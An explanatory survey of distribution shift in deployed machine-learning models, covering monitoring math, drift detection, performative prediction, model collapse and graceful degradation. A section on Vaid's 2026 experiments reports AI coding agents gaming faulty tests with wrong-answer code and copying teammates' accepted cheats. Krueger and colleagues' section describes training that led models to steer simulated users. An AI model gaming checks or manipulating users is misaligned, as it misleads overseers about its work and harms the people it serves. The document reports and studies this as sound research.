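Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10% and nothing in its inputs changes. The operator checks a random sample of cases against their true outcomes, or *labels*, and wants a test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects the doubling 80% of the time. With p₀ for the old error rate and p₁ for the new one, a standard approximation gives the number of labelled cases it needs:

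n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here the two terms in the numerator are about 0.36 and 0.25. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives 12.2, and squaring that gives about 150 cases. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher number. If the operator samples five cases a day, it needs 30 days to collect 150. If each outcome also takes 90 days to arrive, as it would for a loan that counts as bad after three missed payments, the alarm comes about 120 days after the change.

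The table repeats the calculation for other changes, always with a wait of 90 days for each outcome.

| Change in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Days to alarm at five cases a day | Days to alarm at one case a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 22 | 95 | 112 |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| 5% to 7% | 820 | 254 | 910 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,120 | 714 | 3,210 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 410 | 1,690 |

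A larger budget for checking helps only up to a point, because no alarm can come before the first outcomes are known. A smaller shift can also cause more harm than a larger one because it takes longer to detect. If the model makes 1,000 decisions a day, a rise in its error rate from 5% to 10% causes about 6,000 extra errors before the alarm. A rise to only 6% causes about 7,100, because it goes undetected for six times as long.

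These figures are optimistic because they assume a single test that begins on the day of the change, and nobody knows the date of a silent shift. An operator who runs the same test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Some tests limit the total risk of false alarms however long the monitoring goes on, but they generally need more evidence before they raise an alarm. Outcomes can also be missing. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so a model's own decisions can hide some of its errors.

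### Monitoring without outcomes

Outcomes are often late or absent, so engineers commonly track changes in the data instead, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The standard tool is a *two-sample test*. It measures how far a sample of recent inputs differs from a sample of old ones, then shuffles the two together many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference as large. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared such tests in a study that became a standard reference. They found that how likely a test is to detect a shift depends on the type of shift, how engineers represent the data and how many dimensions the data have, according to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026).

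*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent design for data that arrive one item at a time. A small network learns to predict which of two items is newer. If nothing has changed, its predictions are right half the time. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after each right prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm at 100. Thirteen right predictions in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, but without a shift, the probability of the total ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

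Luo and colleagues also explain why inputs are worth monitoring even when outcomes are available. Performance can hold up as conditions deteriorate, then collapse, as a bolt can loosen for months without effect until it falls out. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a study that includes the arrival of covid-19 in chest X-rays, similarly found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect changes in the data.

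Many changes in the data do no harm, so a monitor can also make the opposite error of raising a false alarm. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two diagnostic models on the results. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then constructed changes that could not affect the outputs. The last step of each model computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the image and W and b are fixed. Adding to h any nonzero δ for which Wδ = 0 changes the representation but leaves every output the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six changes of this kind, and the output monitor for none.

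The size of the change in the representation also did not predict how much worse the models' probability estimates would get. Two summaries of that change predicted the damage no better than a simple average of the damage in other cases, while the shift in the average predicted probability cut the prediction error by about half. The ranking of the monitors changed for other measures of accuracy. Both models fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, but this weakness is less serious because the contrast between harmless and detectable changes recurred in two better models.

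Another group of methods uses disagreement between models and is meant to respond only to harmful changes. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample alternative versions of a model that fit the old data about equally well, then measure how often their predictions differ from the original's on new cases. More disagreement than usual suggests that the old data are no longer enough to determine the answer.

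The experimenters tested the idea on photographs collected to imitate an older set, though models do worse on the newer one. With 50 photographs, three tests that compare inputs detected the shift in only 4% or 5% of trials, below the 10% false-alarm rate the experimenters allowed. The new method detected it in 74% of trials, and an earlier disagreement method in 83%. But for heart patients from different hospitals, one of the input tests did best, with 98% against 69% for the new method.

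Researchers can also estimate accuracy directly from a model's confidence. A classifier normally assigns a probability to each answer, and if those probabilities were well calibrated, their average would equal its accuracy. They tend to be too high, however. One correction, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses old cases with known outcomes to find a confidence threshold such that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new answers above that threshold is the estimated accuracy.

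*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on three image-classification tasks with 197 different shifts. The threshold method's estimates of accuracy were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Estimates from a method that subtracts the model's past overconfidence from its current confidence were off by 10.4. When the new images came only from the two categories that were rarest in training, the average error of existing methods was 27 points, and a separate correction for each category reduced it only to 21.7. The doubling of errors in the worked example lowers accuracy by only slightly more than 4.4 points, so even an estimate as accurate as the threshold method's may not reveal it.

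All these methods depend on the relation between inputs and outcomes staying roughly the same. To prove that disagreement indicates real deterioration, Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that each input has the same correct answer before and after the shift. In the lending example, a confidence-based estimate would be the same in worlds A and B.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a problem. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. A sudden fall in recorded customer activity may mean that customers have lost interest or that a data-processing job has failed. The company may need to retrain the model if customers have lost interest, but retraining it on the output of a broken job would build the fault into the model.

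### Audits with fresh labels

The remaining option is to check some cases against the truth and get as much as possible out of each check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many produced by a second model. In its simplest form their estimate is

error rate = error rate on unlabelled cases, judged by the second model + (true error rate − error rate judged by the second model), both on the labelled cases

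The part in brackets corrects for the second model's mistakes, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad that model is. The method does require a steady supply of true labels from a random sample of current cases.

In an image test with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the researchers gradually added noise. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm around step 760, and a monitor using only true labels raised one around step 800. A monitor that used no labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the test. The researchers also monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, which they made harder from step 200. Its error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true labels raised one at about step 530.

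These gains are modest, and the tests supplied every true label immediately. If outcomes took 90 days, that wait would be added, because the method makes better use of the labels that have arrived but doesn't speed up the arrival of new ones.

### Fluent text and long projects

A legal memo can be written in many acceptable ways, so it can't be checked against an answer key as an exam question can. A qualified person has to read it to find out whether it is sound. If an organisation can afford to have an expert check one memo a week, it will need almost three years to collect the 150 cases in the worked example.

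The expert will also miss some errors, especially if the model writes equally well when it is wrong. Suppose reviewers catch half of the faulty memos and never fault a sound one. If the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, their records will show a rise from 2.5% to 5%, which takes about 310 cases to detect instead of 150. The problem is worse if the new errors are harder to spot than the old ones. If reviewers caught 60% of the faulty memos before the change but catch only 30% afterwards, they will record an error rate of 3% both times, and the shift will not show up in the audit. An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, though these may be easier to find than the model's own.

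A rise in the failure rate is also hard to detect in long projects carried out by AI agents, because there are few of them. A company might complete ten such projects a month and need half a year to judge each one. It would then take 21 months to detect a doubling of the failure rate, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Checking individual steps provides far more data, but every step can look reasonable in a project that answers the wrong question. A system with an aim its developers did not intend may also pass any check in which that aim does not conflict with the intended one.

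Published tests offer little guidance here. The language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to this kind of work than the image studies, but it still used short answers that a computer could mark.

### Whether capable models can help

Better AI may well make silent shifts rarer. Many shifts are silent only because the operator monitors just a few numbers. A general model could also read suppliers' notices, customer complaints and changes in the law, and connect changes in the world to the predictions they affect. In terms of the two worlds, x would then include enough information to tell them apart. Capable models can also produce some labels, by running a program or looking up a citation, for a fraction of what an expert charges. If a model could reliably label 1,000 cases a day as they came in, it would have the 150 from the worked example within hours.

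The experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some direct evidence. They repeated the language-model test with five different models as the second judge. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The error had passed its limit at step 280, so the better judge shortened the delay by about a quarter, from 229 steps to 170. GPT-4.1 is an old model by late-2026 standards, so current ones might do better.

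But the shift in that test favoured a stronger judge. The questions became harder while the right answers stayed the same, and a more capable model can answer more of them correctly. After a concept shift, the right answers have changed, and two models trained on similar records may both give the old ones. The judge would then mark wrong answers as correct. The method of Zhang and colleagues guards against this by using recent cases with true labels to estimate how closely the judge's verdicts match those labels. It gives the judge less weight as the match gets worse. If the judge has become useless, its weight falls towards zero and the alarm comes about as late as it would with true labels alone.

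## Shifts that AI systems cause themselves

A *self-caused shift* comes from the use of AI systems, whereas the coronavirus would have spread just as it did without Instacart's model. If a bank's model predicts a high risk that a borrower will default, the bank may charge that borrower more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Next year's records then differ from the ones the bank trained its model on, partly because of the model.

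An outside shock changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), or of outcomes given inputs, p(y|x), and leaves engineers with a new distribution to fit. When an AI system causes the shift itself, these distributions depend on the model f, so retraining f, the usual fix in 2020, changes them again each time.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the difference between outside and self-caused shifts with software that predicts car crashes. If engineers trained it on summer data, snowy roads are an outside shift. If the software warns drivers and they brake in time, the resulting fall in crashes is self-caused. Preventing crashes is the software's purpose, so self-caused shifts need not be harmful.

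A monitor may raise the same alarm in either case. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a company changes its rule for which customers to contact, so a second model suddenly has to rank special offers for a different group of people.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and identifies five places where a decision can feed back into the system that made it. The decision can affect who comes forward, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, what happens to them, and which cases enter the training data.

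### From the Lucas critique to performative prediction

Economists studied forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

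The best-known version of the problem concerns government policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised fitting a model of the economy to past data and then using it to simulate untried policies. The numbers in such a model summarise how people behaved under the old policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*.

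Lucas's main example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Producers see the price of their own goods rise before they know whether all prices are rising, and some of them mistake general inflation for stronger demand and produce more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have long expected 2% inflation and k is 0.5. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who fits a line to these years will conclude that 4% inflation raises output by 1%. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears.

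Forecasters' good record did not count against this argument. Lucas noted that they kept correcting their models for recent errors, and he described this practice as treating the models' coefficients as if they drifted at random. The Kalman filter that later helped to repair the French electricity forecast works in much the same way. Such corrections can keep next quarter's forecast accurate, but they do not help predict the long-run effects of a new policy, because the coefficients will change in response to it.

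In Lucas's argument, a policy causes the shift. The prediction itself can also cause it, as Morgenstern feared. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this case into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Some performative predictions tend to fulfil themselves, like the bank's, while others defeat themselves, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road leads drivers to crowd onto it.

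### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other setting of its parameters would have a lower average error on the data that arise when people use the model as it is. An engineer who retrained a stable model on those data would get the same model back.

Retraining may not lead to a stable model. In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A road would behave this way if it were clear whenever a jam was forecast and jammed whenever one wasn't. Each retraining reverses the previous forecast, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

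Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining does settle down, assuming enough data each time. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least amount of shifting that would turn one into the other.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the penalty for errors can change when the data or θ change.
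- γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upward around its lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under this condition. If any of the assumptions fails, in some cases retraining never converges.

A small example shows both the condition and its limits. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 borrowers would default if the bank made no forecast. The bank forecasts t defaults per 1,000 and raises its interest rate in proportion, which pushes the average outcome to

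average outcome = 10 + e × t

Here e is the number of extra defaults that each forecast default causes. The bank retrains by setting its next forecast to the last average outcome. If the penalty is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1, so the theorem requires e to be between −1 and 1. The first rounds with e = 0.5 are as follows.

| Round | Forecast | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
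| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves each time and eventually vanishes, but by then the number of defaults has doubled. When e is below 1, the forecast approaches 10/(1 − e), so with e = 0.9 it would approach 100, ten times the original level. When e is above 1, there is no limit. At e = 1.2 the forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing until something outside the formula stops them, at the latest when they reach 1,000 defaults per 1,000 borrowers.

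A bank that tracks its errors would soon notice the runaway case, because the errors also grow. It could easily miss the case with e = 0.5, because the model would be somewhat inaccurate at first and improve with every retraining, just as it would in a successful response to a virus.

### Accurate predictions in a changed world

Fresh labels are the main defence against silent shifts, but they do not help the bank, because it already knows the true outcomes and its forecasts match them. An accuracy check only compares predictions with actual outcomes, so it cannot show what would have happened without the model.

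According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model can reduce its error under these conditions through *learning* (fitting the current data better) and through *steering* (moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict). The total change in error is the sum of the two effects, so a record of accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed.

Losing the people for whom a system works badly can have the same effect as steering. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which have worked less well for non-native speakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users are native speakers, and that the software recognizes speech correctly 95% of the time for them and 75% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 91%. If half of the non-native speakers stop using it, accuracy rises to 92.8%, although the software has not improved for anyone. The new recordings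 then contain fewer non-native voices, and the next version may work even less well for non-native speakers.

A stable model can still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the penalty curves sharply enough and the data respond only weakly to the model, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest error on the data it produces. When the response is stronger, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the model for which this error is highest. The paper mentions a student who is predicted to do poorly on an exam, studies less as a result, and then does poorly.

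*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If the forecast is a probability p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be almost perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. Nothing in the results would suggest that the forecasts had any influence. Yet they are no more informative than a coin toss, and their average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecaster who always announced 0 would have an average squared error of 0.01, because the event would happen only 1% of the time.

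The same paper proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect the outcomes. This answers Morgenstern's doubt that accurate social forecasts are possible, but it also means that calibration is weak evidence that a forecast is useful or harmless.

The bank could discover its influence by charging a random group of borrowers the old interest rate. About 10 in 1,000 of them would default, compared with 20 in 1,000 of the rest. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explores ways to detect such influence in a stream of data.

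### Training methods that exploit influence

The bank's retraining procedure does not account for how its forecasts affect later data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked whether other training methods would produce models that exploit such effects to improve their scores. They call a self-caused shift an *auto-induced distributional shift*. They built two very simple tests in which a model can do better either by performing the task or by making the task easier.

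In one test, a model has to guess two numbers that vary randomly around zero, and the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Guessing slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the first number but removes the whole variance of the second, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is greater than 0.25.

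Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, did not produce the trick. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the size of the adjustments. Large populations often failed the test. The selection step favours any copy whose current errors are small, including one that has made its own task easier.

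The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a model plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The researchers set the training to count only the immediate reward, so the model should always defect. Models trained with a basic learning method did defect, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation. So did a different outer-loop method that scored the model over several steps.

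Setting a system to ignore the future does not always make it behave that way, even when the training method has no outer selection. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A model that mostly repeats its last action will usually earn 0 when it cooperates, because it cooperated the step before, and −½ when it defects, because it defected the step before. Its estimates therefore make cooperation look better than it is for a single step.

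Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves models between several copies of the environment. If a model makes its environment easier, the next model to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours models that do this. In both tests, this brought the results close to those of ordinary training, though with ten models and selection at every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

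Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. The researchers programmed its simulated users to become more interested in the topics they saw, and to visit more or less often depending on whether they liked the top article. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among models that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level it caused less, so a trial with a weak model might have given false reassurance.

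The users' responses were built into the simulation, so it doesn't show how much real recommendations change people. It does show that the choice of training method can determine whether a model exploits its influence, even when its score is calculated the same way. The model does what its score rewards, unlike in goal misgeneralization, where a system pursues an unintended aim that its training failed to rule out.

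Later research extended the idea to language models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey cites 2024 work by Pan and colleagues in which feedback encouraged generative models to game their objectives and caused harms that did not appear in accuracy tests. It also cites a 2023 study in which Taori and Hashimoto showed how feedback can amplify biases in training data.

### Many models acting alike

Dividing the work among several systems does not necessarily weaken a self-caused shift. Suppose that ten banks share the market in the earlier example and that each bank's forecast has a tenth of the original effect:

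average outcome = 10 + 0.05 × (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀)

If the banks train similar models on the same public data, they will all make roughly the same forecast, t. Their forecasts then sum to 10t, the outcome is 10 + 0.5t, and defaults double as before. But a bank that tests its influence by changing only its own forecast will find that a change of 1 moves the outcome by 0.05, and it may reasonably ignore that effect.

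Using different models would reduce the effect of their errors. If all ten forecasts are too high by the same amount s, defaults rise by 0.5s. If the ten errors are independent and of typical size s, they partly cancel, and defaults typically change by about 0.16s. But the forecasts would still be pulled upward together, because every bank learns from the same rising default rate.

Language models can also affect later models, because AI-written text accumulates on the web and developers may train new models on it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in the Nature article *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next version on that text and repeated the process. Later versions performed worse and reflected the original data less accurately, an effect called *model collapse*. Rare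 cases tend to disappear first.

Sampling alone can produce the effect. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, using the average squared distance from the mean as its estimate of the variance. That estimate is on average 1% too low, so the variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to about 5% after 300. Extreme values, which may be the most useful when conditions are unusual, become very rare.

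A modest amount of real data largely prevents this. If 10% of the numbers in each generation come from the original source, the expected variance never falls below about 91% of the original. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers do not normally throw away old data. When they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, their models did not collapse.

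Model collapse is therefore a likely result of one particular practice, which developers can avoid as long as they keep enough human-made data. New events remain a difficulty, because an archive from before AI-written text became common contains nothing about them, and recent text is the hardest to sort into human-written and machine-written.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI systems can cause a shift without being retrained. When AI agents work in a team, what one agent produces becomes part of what the others read, so their inputs can change within minutes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each model session once per round. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

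Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled "accepted".

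Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before any teammate had produced work they could see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

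Among agents who saw a cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could exaggerate the influence of teammates, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the next to do the same. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid chose what the record contained. After Vaid added a single accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44%. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 86%, from only 9% before, and GPT-5.6 Terra's more than tripled, from 17% to 58%.

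Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The record seems to have given agents both a sign that cheating was permitted and a working method, which they could still use when the cheat was labelled "rejected".

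To study the spread over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

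The cheating did not always continue. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

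These experiments show that testing a model alone can be misleading, because its inputs do not include other agents' accepted cheats. Ordinary monitoring would also have been misleading. Correct programs always failed the faulty test, so the acceptance rate would have risen as cheating spread.

Some models were much more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This is encouraging, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a deliberate fault, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in companies.

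### Whether wider use makes these shifts more important

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that the influence of a prediction depends on its scale, reach and visibility. A traffic forecast with a hundred users cannot cause a jam, but one with millions might. The lending formula suggests that the effect can grow faster than the number of users. Suppose that e, the number of extra defaults caused by each forecast default, is proportional to the share of lenders using the model, and would be 0.9 if they all used it. Defaults then settle at 11 per 1,000 instead of 10 when 10% of lenders use the model, at 18 when 50% do, and at 53 when 90% do. The increase at 90% use is about 43 times the increase at 10%.

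That calculation assumes that predictions are self-fulfilling and that people respond to them linearly. A self-defeating forecast, such as a warning of heavy traffic, can instead dampen extremes, unless so many drivers follow it that they overreact. Competition may also limit influence: in a simple economic model that the survey describes, having just two firms with interchangeable services leaves neither able to steer its users. But this result concerns one firm changing its own model, so it does not rule out a joint effect when firms' models all change together.

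Measurements from systems in use cover only the first part of the process, in which a system's choices affect what people do. The survey reports online experiments in which consistently moving a search result down from first place changed its traffic by as much as 66%. It also estimates, in a thought experiment based partly on assumed market shares, that Google could influence about 30% of a competing shopping service's traffic. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on a study of search advertisements in which the first position received 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, an increase of about 21%.

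These effects are large enough to change the data that search and advertising companies collect. But the studies that measured them did not follow a model through several rounds of retraining to see whether the effects accumulated. The evidence for accumulation comes from mathematics and simulations, including one of credit scoring by Perdomo and colleagues, who used real borrowers' data but programmed how the borrowers would respond. Vaid observed real models influencing each other, though in a laboratory. The idea that AI systems will together move whole markets or professions away from the conditions they learned is still a conjecture.

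The effects of a shift that an AI system causes are easier to measure than those of a pandemic, because a company can withhold its model from a random group of customers and compare them with the rest. Nobody could do the same with the virus. This method works best while the model is one influence among many. If most lenders use similar models, a borrower whom one bank exempts from its model will still be affected by the others, and there may be no unaffected group for comparison.

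## What it means to degrade gracefully

One reply to the argument from the 2020 failures is that general AI models will *degrade gracefully* in new conditions. In engineering, this usually means that error grows in proportion to the change in conditions, and that the system gives warning and has a safe fallback. But people use the phrase for several different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

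Degrading gracefully can mean that error rises only a little when conditions change, or that error is still low afterwards, however much it rose. It can also mean that accuracy recovers quickly, as it did for French electricity forecasts once engineers had adjusted them. Or it can mean that the system detects when it can't handle the conditions and hands over to something safe, such as a person or a simple rule. Safety engineers have had similar trouble with "resilience". Woods (2015) sorted its uses into four groups, including recovery from a shock, robustness, and the ability to stretch when a surprise tests a system's limits.

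### Three models, one shift

A model can degrade less gracefully than another and still be the better one to use. Suppose a change in conditions raises model A's error rate from 1% to 5% and model B's from 3% to 6%. A's error rate has risen fivefold, by four percentage points, while B's has doubled, by three. B has degraded more gracefully by both measures, but A still makes fewer mistakes, with 50 in 1,000 cases compared to B's 60.

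The size of the rise matters mainly because it helps predict the error under a larger shift. If error grows linearly with the size of the shift, a shift twice as large would bring both models to 9%, and one three times as large would bring A to 13% and B to 12%. But we can't tell from one shift whether the growth is linear.

A quick recovery can also change the ranking. Suppose each model handles 1,000 cases a day, and engineers can restore B to its old accuracy in ten days but need 100 to repair A. Over those 100 days, A makes 5,000 mistakes. B makes 600 in the first ten days and 2,700 in the other 90, or 3,300 in all.

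Now add model C, which is less accurate than either. If it had to answer all 1,000 of the shifted cases, it would get 80 wrong. But it passes the 200 cases it is least sure about to a person, and these include 60 of the 80 mistakes. It therefore answers 800 cases and gets 20 wrong. Let each declined case cost 1 unit for the person's time, and each confident mistake cost m units. The total costs are then

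A: 50m  B: 60m  C: 20m + 200

| Cost of a confident mistake (m) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 240 |
| 6 | 300 | 360 | 320 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 600 |

C does better than B when the penalty for a mistake is above 5 units, and better than A when it is above about 6.7. C is the worst choice for recommending films and probably the best for reading scans.

C's advantage depends on its declining the cases it would otherwise get wrong. If it declined 200 cases at random, 64 of its 80 mistakes would remain, and it would cost more than A or B at any value of m. A concept shift could have much the same effect, because a model computes its confidence from its inputs, which may look the same as before. The person also needs enough time to handle the declined cases. A larger shift might lead C to decline 900 cases when the person can handle only 300. Some systems,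 such as a car at speed, cannot simply decline because they have to do something.

Tests of real models show similar conflicts. *ControlledShifts* (2026) ranked models that predict how road users will move, once by how well they predicted in shifted conditions and once by how little their performance changed. The two rankings were nearly opposite. All the learned models performed much better than a naive reference model, but their performance also dropped more than the naive model's did.

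In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of models that control robots, the better of two models before the shift was the worse one after it. Its success rate fell from 97.8% to 70.1%, while the other's fell from 93.3% to 73.8%. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the type of shift. Every model still succeeded more than 46% of the time after one change in the wording of instructions, but a change in how the robot carried out its movements cut two models' success rates to 0% and 5%.

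### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better in shifted conditions as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a technique has made a model more robust or just more accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They tested 204 image classifiers, most of which had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For each shift they fitted a curve, β, to the results of standard models. It gives the accuracy to expect on shifted images from a model with a given accuracy on ordinary ones. *Effective robustness* is any accuracy beyond that:

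effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

As an invented example, suppose standard models with 99% accuracy on ordinary data usually reach 96% after the shift, and those with 97% usually reach 92%. Model A gets 99% on ordinary data and 95% after the shift, so its effective robustness is −1 point. Model B gets 97% on ordinary data and 94% after the shift, so its effective robustness is +2 points. B does better than expected, but A is still more accurate after the shift.

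Taori and colleagues therefore recommended also checking *relative robustness*, which is how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on the shifted data. The two measures gave opposite results in one of their tests, which used a model's worst prediction from a run of neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist tiny, deliberate alterations to images scored an average of 6.7 points above expectation. But among models of one common design, the same training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points.

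The method works only if ordinary accuracy is a good predictor of accuracy after the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that it predicted well for many shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. It predicted poorly for tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift.

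Researchers can fit β only after they have collected data from the new conditions and tested many models on it, so they cannot calculate effective robustness for a shift that has never happened.

### What CLIP seemed to show

Most of the techniques Taori and colleagues examined did not help with natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but that was unreliable, since some models trained on 100 times as much data gained nothing.

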